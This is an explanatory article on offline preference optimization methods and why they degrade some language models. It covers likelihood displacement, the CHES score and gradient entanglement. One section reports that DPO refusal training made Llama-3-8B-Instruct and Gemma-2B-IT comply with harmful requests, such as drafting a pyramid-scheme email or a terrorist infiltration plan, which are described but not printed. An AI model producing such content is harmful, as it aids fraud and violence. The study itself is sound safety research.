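# Why offline preference optimization breaks some language models and not others

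## How offline preference optimization works and what counts as breaking a model

Offline preference optimization is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. Developers collect all the examples before training starts, and training then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

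The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly. DPO skips both steps. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models trained with DPO, alone or mixed with another method. Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one.

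Offline preference optimization often works. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used DPO to raise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 26.0% to 40.3%. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. With much the same training method, some other models barely change, some lose skills they had, and some end up printing one token over and over.

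### Models, answers and preference pairs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the answer so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. This product is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so researchers use its natural logarithm, the log-probability, measured in nats. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and a fall of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

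Pretraining sets these probabilities from a very large body of text. A model with no further training is called a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. It trains the model to reproduce example answers, which teaches it to respond to instructions instead of continuing a text. Each stage ends in a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, from which the next stage can start. Rafailov and colleagues start DPO from the SFT checkpoint. When they don't have one, they first train on the better answers alone to bring the starting model closer to the source of the data.

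Offline preference optimization trains on preference pairs, each with a chosen answer (the better one) and a rejected answer (the worse one). Human raters or a strong model can supply the labels. It also matters who wrote the answers. Data are on-policy if the model being trained wrote the answers, and off-policy if they came from elsewhere. To build on-policy pairs, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting checkpoint, scored them with a ranking model, and kept the best and the worst. Lambert describes off-policy pairs in which the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen answer and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the rejected one, an approach used for Olmo 3.

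Offline training can begin with on-policy answers, but as the model changes, they no longer match what it would produce. Online training avoids this by sampling new answers throughout. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Offline DPO raised its accuracy on the Math500 problem set from 47.4% to 53.7%. The same loss reached 58.9% when the answers came from a copy of the model updated every 100 steps. Offline data therefore produced a smaller gain here, even though it didn't break the model.

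Preference training can update all of a model's weights or only a small addition to them. The usual method for the latter is LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But training fewer numbers does not guarantee a small change in behaviour, because the product can still shift every output of the layer.

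### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the objective that RLHF already used. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer, and $r(x,y)$ for a reward that measures how good the answer is. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, normally the starting checkpoint. The aim is high reward with a penalty for leaving the reference:

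$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over answers sampled from the model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the same answers, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference.

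This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by turning the equation inside out, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

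$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

A standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that a rater picks one answer over another depend only on the difference between their rewards. It sets that probability to $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Putting the trainable model in place of the ideal one, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed labels, gives the DPO loss:

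$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

The average now runs over the pairs in the dataset. The inner brackets contain the margin, which measures how much more the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model did. Training begins at a margin of zero, where the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, and every increase in the margin lowers the loss.

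### A falling loss and a less likely chosen answer

The loss depends only on the difference between two changes, the change in the chosen answer's log-probability and the change in the rejected answer's. Suppose the reference model assigns the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 nats and the rejected answer −55, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Training moves them to −70 and −115. The chosen answer has lost 20 nats and the rejected answer 60, so the margin is 40 and the scaled margin is 4. The loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.018, even though the chosen answer is now $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times less likely than before.

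A run that made the chosen answer more likely could finish with exactly the same loss:

| State | Chosen (nats) | Rejected (nats) | Margin | Scaled margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −50 | −55 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both answers fall | −70 | −115 | 40 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Chosen answer rises | −40 | −85 | 40 | 4 | 0.018 |

How serious a drop by a factor of 485 million is depends partly on the length of the chosen answer. If the answer is 100 tokens long, its average token has gone from a probability of about 0.61 to about 0.50, and the model may simply have spread some probability over other wordings. Over ten tokens, the same drop of 20 nats would be a drastic change. In both cases other texts must gain the lost probability, because the probabilities of all texts sum to one, and the loss function has no term for which texts gain it.

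The chosen answer's probability can fall even though the loss includes a push to raise it and a push to lower the rejected answer's. Both pushes are part of the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's weights. The same weights produce both answers, so lowering one can also lower the other, particularly when the model represents the two in similar ways. Both pushes are multiplied by the same factor, $\sigma(-\text{scaled margin})$. In the example, this factor shrinks from 0.5 to 0.018, so by the time the chosen answer has lost its 20 nats, the pair hardly affects training and little pushes the answer's probability back up. But Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this factor could make a model degenerate.

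The derivation builds the penalty for leaving the reference model into the ideal solution, but the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that the penalty holds only at that solution and not on the way there. The solution can also be extreme. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a pair in which raters always pick the same answer. The Bradley–Terry model can represent that only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal DPO policy gives the rejected answer zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. Most preference datasets have a single label per pair, so the loss treats every pair in them as if raters always picked the same answer.

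In practice, $\beta$ mostly determines how far training widens the margin before the loss flattens out. Reaching a loss of 0.018 takes a margin of 4 nats at $\beta=1$, 40 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 400 nats at $\beta=0.01$. A larger $\beta$ therefore tends to keep the model closer to the reference.

### IPO and SimPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as an alternative to DPO. Unlike DPO, IPO penalizes the squared distance between the margin and a fixed finite target, $1/(2\beta)$, so it penalizes a margin above the target as much as one the same distance below.

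At $\beta=0.1$ the target margin is 5 nats, far short of the 40 in the example. This curbs runaway margins but does not keep the chosen answer's probability from falling. A model that lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 20 nats and that of the rejected one by 25 hits the target exactly. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers and not the probability of either.

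Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a small example of how much the loss can leave undetermined. A reference model spreads its probability evenly over three possible answers, and the data compare only two of them. Any model with the right probability ratio between those two minimizes the IPO loss, even if it puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, about which the data contain no information. The problem is much larger for a real language model, which can write an enormous number of answers to each prompt when the dataset contains only two.

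SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, drops the reference model altogether. It compares average log-probabilities per token and requires the chosen answer to lead by a target margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Because $\beta$ multiplies a per-token average instead of a total, its usual values are much larger than in DPO. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5, with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. When they removed the division by length, their model produced long, repetitive text.

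The argument for SimPO is that the average log-probability it uses is close to what drives generation. But its loss still depends on the difference between the two answers' averages, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. In the earlier example, with both answers 100 tokens long, $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=1$, moving the log-probabilities from −50 and −55 to −70 and −115 cuts the SimPO loss from 1.22 to 0.63. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) criticizes SimPO for this and adds a term that limits the drop in log-probability. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of the model. They saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they accept that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss and degenerate.

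### Five outcomes to keep apart

People use "broken" for models in very different states, and a measurement that detects one state can miss another completely.

The mildest case is a harmless fall in the probability of the chosen answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call any case in which the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers both fall likelihood displacement. They call it benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the one that lost it. In one test, they trained Llama-3-8B on a single prompt with "Yes" as the chosen answer and "No" as the rejected one. The probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, and the notable gains went to "yes" and versions of the word with a space in front. The fall is easy to measure by comparing the chosen log-probability before and after training, which many training programs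 already log. Showing that it is harmless also requires checking which answers gained probability.

That second step sometimes reveals a shift toward answers with the opposite meaning, which Razin and colleagues call catastrophic displacement. When OLMo-1B was trained with "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one, "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. The margin still improved as intended because it compares only "No" and "Never". Researchers can't list every full answer that gains probability, so they sample from the model and classify what it writes. For safety training, they usually measure the refusal rate, the share of unsafe prompts that the model declines. A model that prints nonsense also refuses less, so when the rate drops, someone has to check that the new answers comply with the unsafe prompts.

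Capability loss means that the model still writes fluently but does worse at things it could do before, such as arithmetic or logic. Evaluators measure it by running the starting checkpoint and the trained model on tasks with known answers, and comparing both scores with the score from random guessing (25% on four-option questions). Preference pairs about tone or helpfulness may not test these skills at all, in which case their margins don't measure capability loss. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) even reports a correlation of −0.91 between the DPO margin and performance on logic questions across a set of Llama 2 runs, so picking the run with the widest margin would have tended to select a model that was bad at logic.

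A model's win rate, which is how often a judge prefers its answers to another model's, can also fall while other measures improve. Meng and colleagues found that raising $\gamma$ kept improving SimPO's ordering of unseen pairs, while the win rate first rose and then fell. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, saw the win rate of a Pythia 2.8B model decline during DPO while its loss on test data was still falling. Ordinary overfitting would have raised that loss. However, a lower win rate could reflect poorer style as easily as a lost skill.

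In generation collapse, the model's own output degenerates, for instance into one repeated token. *ECHO* (2026) describes a Llama-2-7B model trained with LoRA and a ranking loss on lists of answers for a driving agent. The model passed every ranking metric, but almost every text it generated turned into repetitions of the token "textt". This is possible because training computes the margin by feeding the model the true preceding tokens of a dataset answer at every step and reading off the probability of the next one. During generation, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, so one bad token makes the next more likely, and the margin doesn't measure this effect. The way to detect collapse is to generate text and count repetitions, or to check whether a few tokens have taken up most of the probability that the dataset answers lost. Benchmarks are a poor substitute because, on multiple-choice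 questions, a collapsed model can look like one that has only lost a skill.

The remaining possibility is that the loss falls and the margin grows, but the model behaves much as it did before. Chen and colleagues tracked pairs for which the reference model gave the rejected answer the higher probability. In a Pythia 2.8B run on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, DPO had put fewer than 10% of these pairs in the right order when validation loss was lowest. Most of the growth in the margin came from pairs that were already in the right order.

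If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is $c$ nats higher than for the chosen one, DPO reverses their order only once the loss on that pair falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For $c=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, that threshold is 0.313. If training stops at a loss of 0.4, the margin has grown by about 7 nats and the pair counts as correct under DPO's accuracy measure, but the model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

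A model's behaviour can change even when training does not flip the order of a preference pair. Chen and colleagues found that well-known chat models, including ones trained with DPO, put fewer than 60% of pairs in the right order on common preference datasets, yet these models plainly behave differently from their base models. The direct test is to compare sampled answers and task scores before and after training, using the same prompts and sampling settings.

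## Refusal training that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests

Razin and colleagues also studied likelihood displacement in chat models trained to refuse unsafe requests more often. The training made the models refuse less often. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the requests it had trained on, down from 74.4%. The refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT, the only other model in this experiment, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Safety training often has to balance refusals against helpfulness, but refusal was the only goal of these runs.

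### Building the refusal pairs

The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 450 unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues removed 15 that lacked a human-labelled refusal or non-refusal and split the rest 85/15, which leaves about 370 prompts for training and 65 for testing. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, so the data were on-policy and each model had its own dataset. The benchmark's judge model labelled every answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one of the two answers was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both were of the same type, a reward model called PairRM picked the preferred one.

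Both models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals. For example, Llama twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, in slightly different words, and PairRM preferred one wording. After training on pairs like this, Llama wrote the email when given the same prompt.

Training made one pass over the data with $\beta=0.1$, which took about 12 updates in batches of 32. The refusal rates are averages over three runs, measured on the training prompts, so refusals fell even on the requests used in training. Rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The average log-probability of the chosen answers dropped by 48 nats for Llama and 59 for Gemma, yet Gemma lost fewer of its refusals, though Llama's figure varied a lot between runs.

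Razin and colleagues print example answers from the trained models that are fluent and harmful. In one, Gemma gives a step-by-step plan for a terrorist group to infiltrate a government agency. The researchers do not count how many of the refusals lost in training became usable harmful answers.

The way PairRM ranked refusals did not cause the drop in refusal rates, because breaking the ties at random gave similar results. IPO also lowered refusal rates. But the learning rate may have made the drop larger. Razin and colleagues picked the highest rate at which the loss still ended below its starting value, fifty times the rate in their other DPO experiments. They don't report refusal rates for lower learning rates.

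### One prompt and one-word answers

Other researchers had blamed falling chosen probabilities on limited model capacity, the number of training examples or answer tokens, or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues used their single-prompt tests, with one-token answers, to check whether any of these was necessary for the drop. The prompt asked whether the model would make a given statement, such as that achieving important goals sometimes requires doing bad things.

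Razin and colleagues first used a brief round of SFT on 1,000 such prompts to teach the models to reply with words like "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". They then ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, repeated this with ten prompts for each model and word pair, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at any step. They also ran the experiment on base models without the SFT stage. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during a run, averaged over runs.

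| Model | Chosen / rejected | Fall after SFT | Notable gains by words with a different meaning, after SFT | Fall without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none | 0.86 → 0.28 |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah | 0.46 → 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none | 0.94 → 0.10 |
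| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | 0.99 → 0.00 |

When models were trained after SFT to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell by 0.96 in Llama-3-8B, 0.69 in OLMo-1B and 0.22 in Gemma-2B. The starting checkpoint also mattered. Without SFT, the drop was 0.58 in Gemma and 0.15 in OLMo, reversing their order, so no single property of the model family can explain the differences.

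The lost probability mostly went to other spellings of the chosen word when the two words were opposites, but some of it went to words with the opposite meaning when they were near-synonyms. How reliably this happened also depended on the model. By step 5, "Yes" had gained probability in all eight OLMo runs that trained "No" over "Never", by 0.40 on average. For Gemma, "yes" was among the three biggest gainers in only two of ten runs, and "Yeah" in one. For Llama, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the top three in one run of five.

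The gains for opposite words were also short-lived. By step 25, no such word was among the top three gainers in any DPO run, and most of OLMo's probability had moved to " no" with a space in front. The falls in the table are measured from the chosen word's peak probability. SFT had spread probability over several words, and the first DPO steps usually raised the chosen word's probability before it fell. In four of the six settings with SFT, the chosen word was more likely at the end of the run than at the start, so those four would not count as displacement under the formal definition, which compares these two points.

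The experiment shows that none of the earlier explanations is necessary for a fall, and that probability can shift to an opposite answer before moving elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about where probability ends up after a long run. But preference training often uses each pair only once, as in the refusal experiment, so it could stop before such a shift reverses.

### How lowering one answer lowers another

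A model turns the prompt and the answer so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, an output vector $W_z$. To score a token, the model takes the dot product of the two: it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(z\mid x)=\frac{\exp(W_z\cdot h)}{\sum_v \exp(W_v\cdot h)}$$

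For one-token answers, the difference between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities is $(W_c-W_r)\cdot h$, because both have the same softmax denominator. DPO widens this difference partly by moving the hidden state $h$ in the direction $W_c-W_r$, which also changes the score of every other token $z$ in proportion to $W_z\cdot(W_c-W_r)$. If the chosen and rejected words have similar output vectors, the subtraction cancels most of what they share. The chosen word's score may then rise only a little, while the score of some unrelated or opposite word rises a lot.

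In a made-up example with a vocabulary of three words, the first entry of each output vector roughly represents how negative the word is. Training moves the hidden state from (1, 1) to (0, 3), a step of $W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}=(-1,2)$.

| Word | Output vector | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
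| Never (rejected) | (3, −1) | 2 | −3 | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | −1 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

"Never" is more negative than "No", so training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state away from negative words and makes "Yes" more likely. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 5 nats and the DPO loss at $\beta=0.1$ has dropped from 0.693 to 0.474, but the model now answers "Yes" as often as "No".

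In the example, only the hidden state changes. Real training also changes the output vectors, and with one-token answers this part of the update always favours the chosen word. Razin and colleagues prove that training on a single such pair cannot lower the chosen word's probability if only the output vectors change.

In the real models, the part of $W_c-W_r$ at right angles to the chosen word's output vector was larger in every case than the part along it. This fits the explanation of how probability can reach unrelated words, but it doesn't explain which model's chosen word loses the most probability. The split was most lopsided for Gemma with "No" and "Never" (0.16 along, 3.14 at right angles), yet the probability of "No" fell by only 0.21. OLMo had a much more even split (1.62 and 2.26), and its probability fell by 0.84.

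With longer answers, the chosen answer can lose probability in a second way, because every position in both answers uses the same output vectors. To make a token less likely at a position in the rejected answer with hidden state $h_r$, training subtracts a multiple of $h_r$ from that token's output vector. At a position in the chosen answer with hidden state $h_c$, the same token's score then drops in proportion to $h_r\cdot h_c$. If the two states point in similar directions and the chosen answer has that token at that position, the chosen answer loses probability. If the states are at right angles, this change doesn't affect the token's score there.

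The push to raise the chosen answer's probability works the same way in reverse, and its strength depends on how similar the chosen answer's hidden states are to one another. Whether that probability rises or falls depends on whether this push is stronger than the effect of pushing the rejected answer down.

### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues condense this balance into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $h_{c,k}$ for the hidden state from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen answer, and $h_{r,k}$ for the same in the rejected answer. Then

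$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_c,y_r)=\left(\sum_{k=1}^{|y_c|}h_{c,k}\right)\cdot\left(\sum_{k=1}^{|y_r|}h_{r,k}\right)-\left\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y_c|}h_{c,k}\right\|^2$$

The first term measures how similar the two answers' hidden states are, and the second subtracts the chosen answer's similarity to itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability.

The CHES score simplifies an exact formula in which each pair of positions has a weight between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of these weights were positive on average, and set every weight to one. Because nearly a third of the weights were not positive, the case for CHES depends on how well it works in experiments.

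This example uses a pair of two-token answers and two imaginary models whose hidden states each contain two numbers. Within each model, both answers start from the same hidden state because the model predicts the first token of each from the prompt alone.

| | Chosen states | Sum | Rejected states | Sum | CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0), (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 7 − 5 = 2 |
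| Model B | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0), (−2, 2) | (−1, 2) | 0 − 5 = −5 |

The text of the pair is the same in both rows. Model A represents the two answers similarly and model B does not, so the pair looks risky for A and safe for B.

Length also affects the score. If model A's rejected answer had four tokens and the same average hidden state as the chosen answer, its hidden states would sum to (4, 2) and CHES would rise to 5. Razin and colleagues therefore define a length-normalized version that uses average hidden states instead of sums. In this example, the normalized score would be zero.

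CHES is also computed separately for each pair, although other pairs in the dataset can make displacement worse. This can happen when one prompt's chosen answer is another prompt's rejected answer. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, even pairs without this conflict can lower the probabilities of each other's chosen answers.

### CHES against edit distance

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and three models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For each model, they ranked all pairs by score, which takes one pass through the data and no training. They then selected five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, trained a fresh copy of the model on each group, and recorded the change in the chosen answers' log-probability.

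For every model, ranking the five groups by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on the group with the lowest CHES raised the log-probability of the chosen responses, while training on the group with the highest lowered it severely. IPO gave similar results.

Razin and colleagues ran the same test with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and with the dot product of the two answers' final hidden states. An earlier paper had linked small edit distances to displacement, but neither measure identified the pairs that cause displacement. In almost every group formed with these measures, the chosen answer's log-probability rose, and the few decreases were small.

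A comparison with answer length would have been useful, because the experiment doesn't show how much of the perfect ranking a sort by length difference would have reproduced. The rejected answer is often longer in high-CHES pairs, and the chosen answer is often longer in low-CHES pairs. One of Llama's highest-scoring pairs had a chosen answer of 210 tokens and a rejected one of 425. In one of its lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer was a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and the rejected answer was a 16-token placeholder. Razin and colleagues attribute this pattern to the hidden states. Over 99% of the dot products between different answers' hidden states were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so each extra token in the rejected answer tends to raise the score.

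### Filtering the refusal data

Razin and colleagues used the length-normalized score for the refusal data. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on only the two-refusal pairs, or only the two-non-refusal pairs, reduced refusal rates, as training on the full dataset had.

They then kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores and compared training on those pairs with two alternatives. One added an SFT term to the DPO loss to directly reward a higher probability for the chosen answer. The other replaced the models' own answers with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, in which humans had labelled the chosen answer as a refusal and the rejected one as a non-refusal.

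| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO, lowest 5% by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | higher than with SFT term |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | higher than with SFT term |

Filtering increased refusals even though the log-probability of the chosen answers still fell by 46 and 28 nats. The most likely explanation is that the lost probability went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign, but Razin and colleagues did not measure where it went. The SFT term kept the chosen answers likely but produced fewer refusals than filtering, so choosing between these two runs by chosen log-probability would have selected the worse one. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also describes an SFT term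 that largely suppresses this fall in log-probability under a related DPO loss, but it does not test whether the fall would appear without the term.

The filtered runs used 5% of 370 prompts, or about 18 pairs, which is less than one batch of 32, while the full dataset gave about 12 updates. Less training alone would reduce the damage, and the comparison has no run on a random 5% to separate that effect from the filtering. But less training would not explain why refusals rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, and refusal rates dropped again beyond that.

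Discarding every pair whose two answers have the same label might do the same job as filtering by CHES, and it needs only the judge's labels, not hidden states. The gold pairs come close to testing this, but they also differ in who wrote the answers, and Razin and colleagues trained on them at a fifth of the learning rate. CHES would be more useful on general chat data, where no label shows which answers are too alike. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES improves models there.

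### One dataset, different models

Razin and colleagues describe CHES as model-dependent. It uses a particular model's hidden states, so the same pairs could be dangerous for one model and harmless for another. This would explain much of why one recipe breaks some models and not others, but Razin and colleagues test the prediction only within each model.

The ranking experiment compared five groups of pairs separately for each of Llama, Gemma and OLMo. It did not use CHES scores to predict which model the same pairs would harm most. Comparing scores across models would need care because they depend on the scale of the hidden states, and doubling every hidden state quadruples the score. In the refusal experiment, each model trained on its own answers, so the larger drop for Llama could come from the model, the data, or both.

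CHES can't explain why the models differed in the one-word experiment, even though the experiment compared them on the same words. When answers are one token long, a model predicts both from the same hidden state, so the two terms of the CHES formula cancel and the score is exactly zero for every model. That leaves only the output vectors and the token probabilities as possible explanations.

A direct test would be to find pairs that score high in one model and low in the other, train both models on them, and check whether the model with the higher scores is damaged more. There may be fewer such pairs than the formula suggests. If the ordinary score mostly picks out pairs with long rejected answers, it will pick out much the same pairs in every model. The length-normalized score should differ more between models, but Razin and colleagues used it only on the refusal data, where the models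 had no pairs in common.

The theory behind CHES also leaves out some of the differences between models. It assumes that training can move each hidden state freely, but in a real network the same weights produce all of them. It describes the change only at a single moment, although the hidden states shift as training continues. Work on gradient entanglement, the coupling between the full gradients of the two answers, accounts for the shared weights.

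The probability of chosen responses often falls outside these experiments too. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports such drops for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries and for Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, again with different data for each model. Razin and colleagues do not claim that these drops are usually harmful. When a request is open-ended, the lost probability can easily move to another good answer, but a mathematics problem has so few correct answers that almost any shift away from the chosen one does harm.

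## Mistral-7B fell to chance while Qwen2.5-7B did not

In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same preference pairs, which makes it possible to compare how fragile they are. After DPO, Mistral scored 22.70% on ARC, a set of school science questions that usually have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Qwen scored 67.49%. On MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge with up to ten options per question, Mistral scored 11.66%, also about chance, and Qwen scored 44.32%.

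The proposed explanation is that the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers overlap, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the chosen one. A correction for this overlap brought Mistral's scores back to normal. The mathematics behind this explanation gives a simple condition for when the chosen answer loses probability. But the overlap probably doesn't explain Mistral's chance-level scores, which look more like the result of a numerical or evaluation fault.

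### The training runs

Both models trained on UltraFeedback Binarized, which has about 64,000 prompts. Each prompt had four answers from different models, which GPT-4 scored. The answer with the highest total score became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. The pairs were therefore off-policy for both Mistral and Qwen.

Each model was trained for one pass over the data in batches of 32, or about 2,000 updates. The learning rate was constant, at $3\times10^{-7}$ for Mistral and $5\times10^{-7}$ for Qwen, so a higher rate for Mistral can't explain the gap. Both runs used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision to save memory. The published settings omit $\beta$, so these runs can't be placed in the sweep of $\beta$ on Mistral that a later section describes.

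The two starting checkpoints differed in earlier training as well as model family. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned. Chen, Wu and colleagues call the other checkpoint Mistral-7B-Base and describe no SFT stage for it, but they cite *Zephyr* (2023), which describes a chat model built from Mistral-7B with SFT and then DPO. If the name is accurate, they compared a base model with an instruction-tuned one, and either the family or the earlier training could explain a difference.

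### When the chosen answer loses probability

Where CHES uses hidden states to estimate how one answer affects the other, Chen, Wu and colleagues use the full gradients.

Write $z_c$ and $z_r$ for the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Each has a gradient with respect to the model's weights, $g_c$ and $g_r$. A gradient points in the direction that raises its log-probability fastest, and its length, written $\|g\|$, measures how fast. Most preference losses depend on the weights only through $z_c$ and $z_r$, so training moves the weights $\theta$ along a combination of the two gradients:

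$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=d_c\,g_c-d_r\,g_r$$

Here $d_c$ is how strongly the loss pushes the chosen answer up, and $d_r$ is how strongly it pushes the rejected answer down. The equation describes gradient flow, which treats training as continuous movement instead of a series of small steps. The chain rule gives the rate at which each log-probability changes, as the dot product of its own gradient with this movement:

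$$\frac{dz_c}{dt}=d_c\|g_c\|^2-d_r\,(g_c\cdot g_r)$$

$$\frac{dz_r}{dt}=d_c\,(g_c\cdot g_r)-d_r\|g_r\|^2$$

In the first equation, the chosen answer's own gradient raises its log-probability. The overlap between that gradient and the rejected answer's lowers it if the two point in broadly similar directions, and Chen, Wu and colleagues found that they usually do. They credit Yuan and colleagues (2025) with identifying this coupling, known as gradient entanglement, in margin-based losses.

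DPO gives both answers the same weight, $d_c=d_r=\beta\,\sigma(-\text{scaled margin})$. This weight affects how fast the log-probabilities change but not whether they rise or fall. Let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Let $R=\|g_r\|/\|g_c\|$ be the ratio of their lengths. The chosen answer then loses probability whenever

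$$\rho R>1$$

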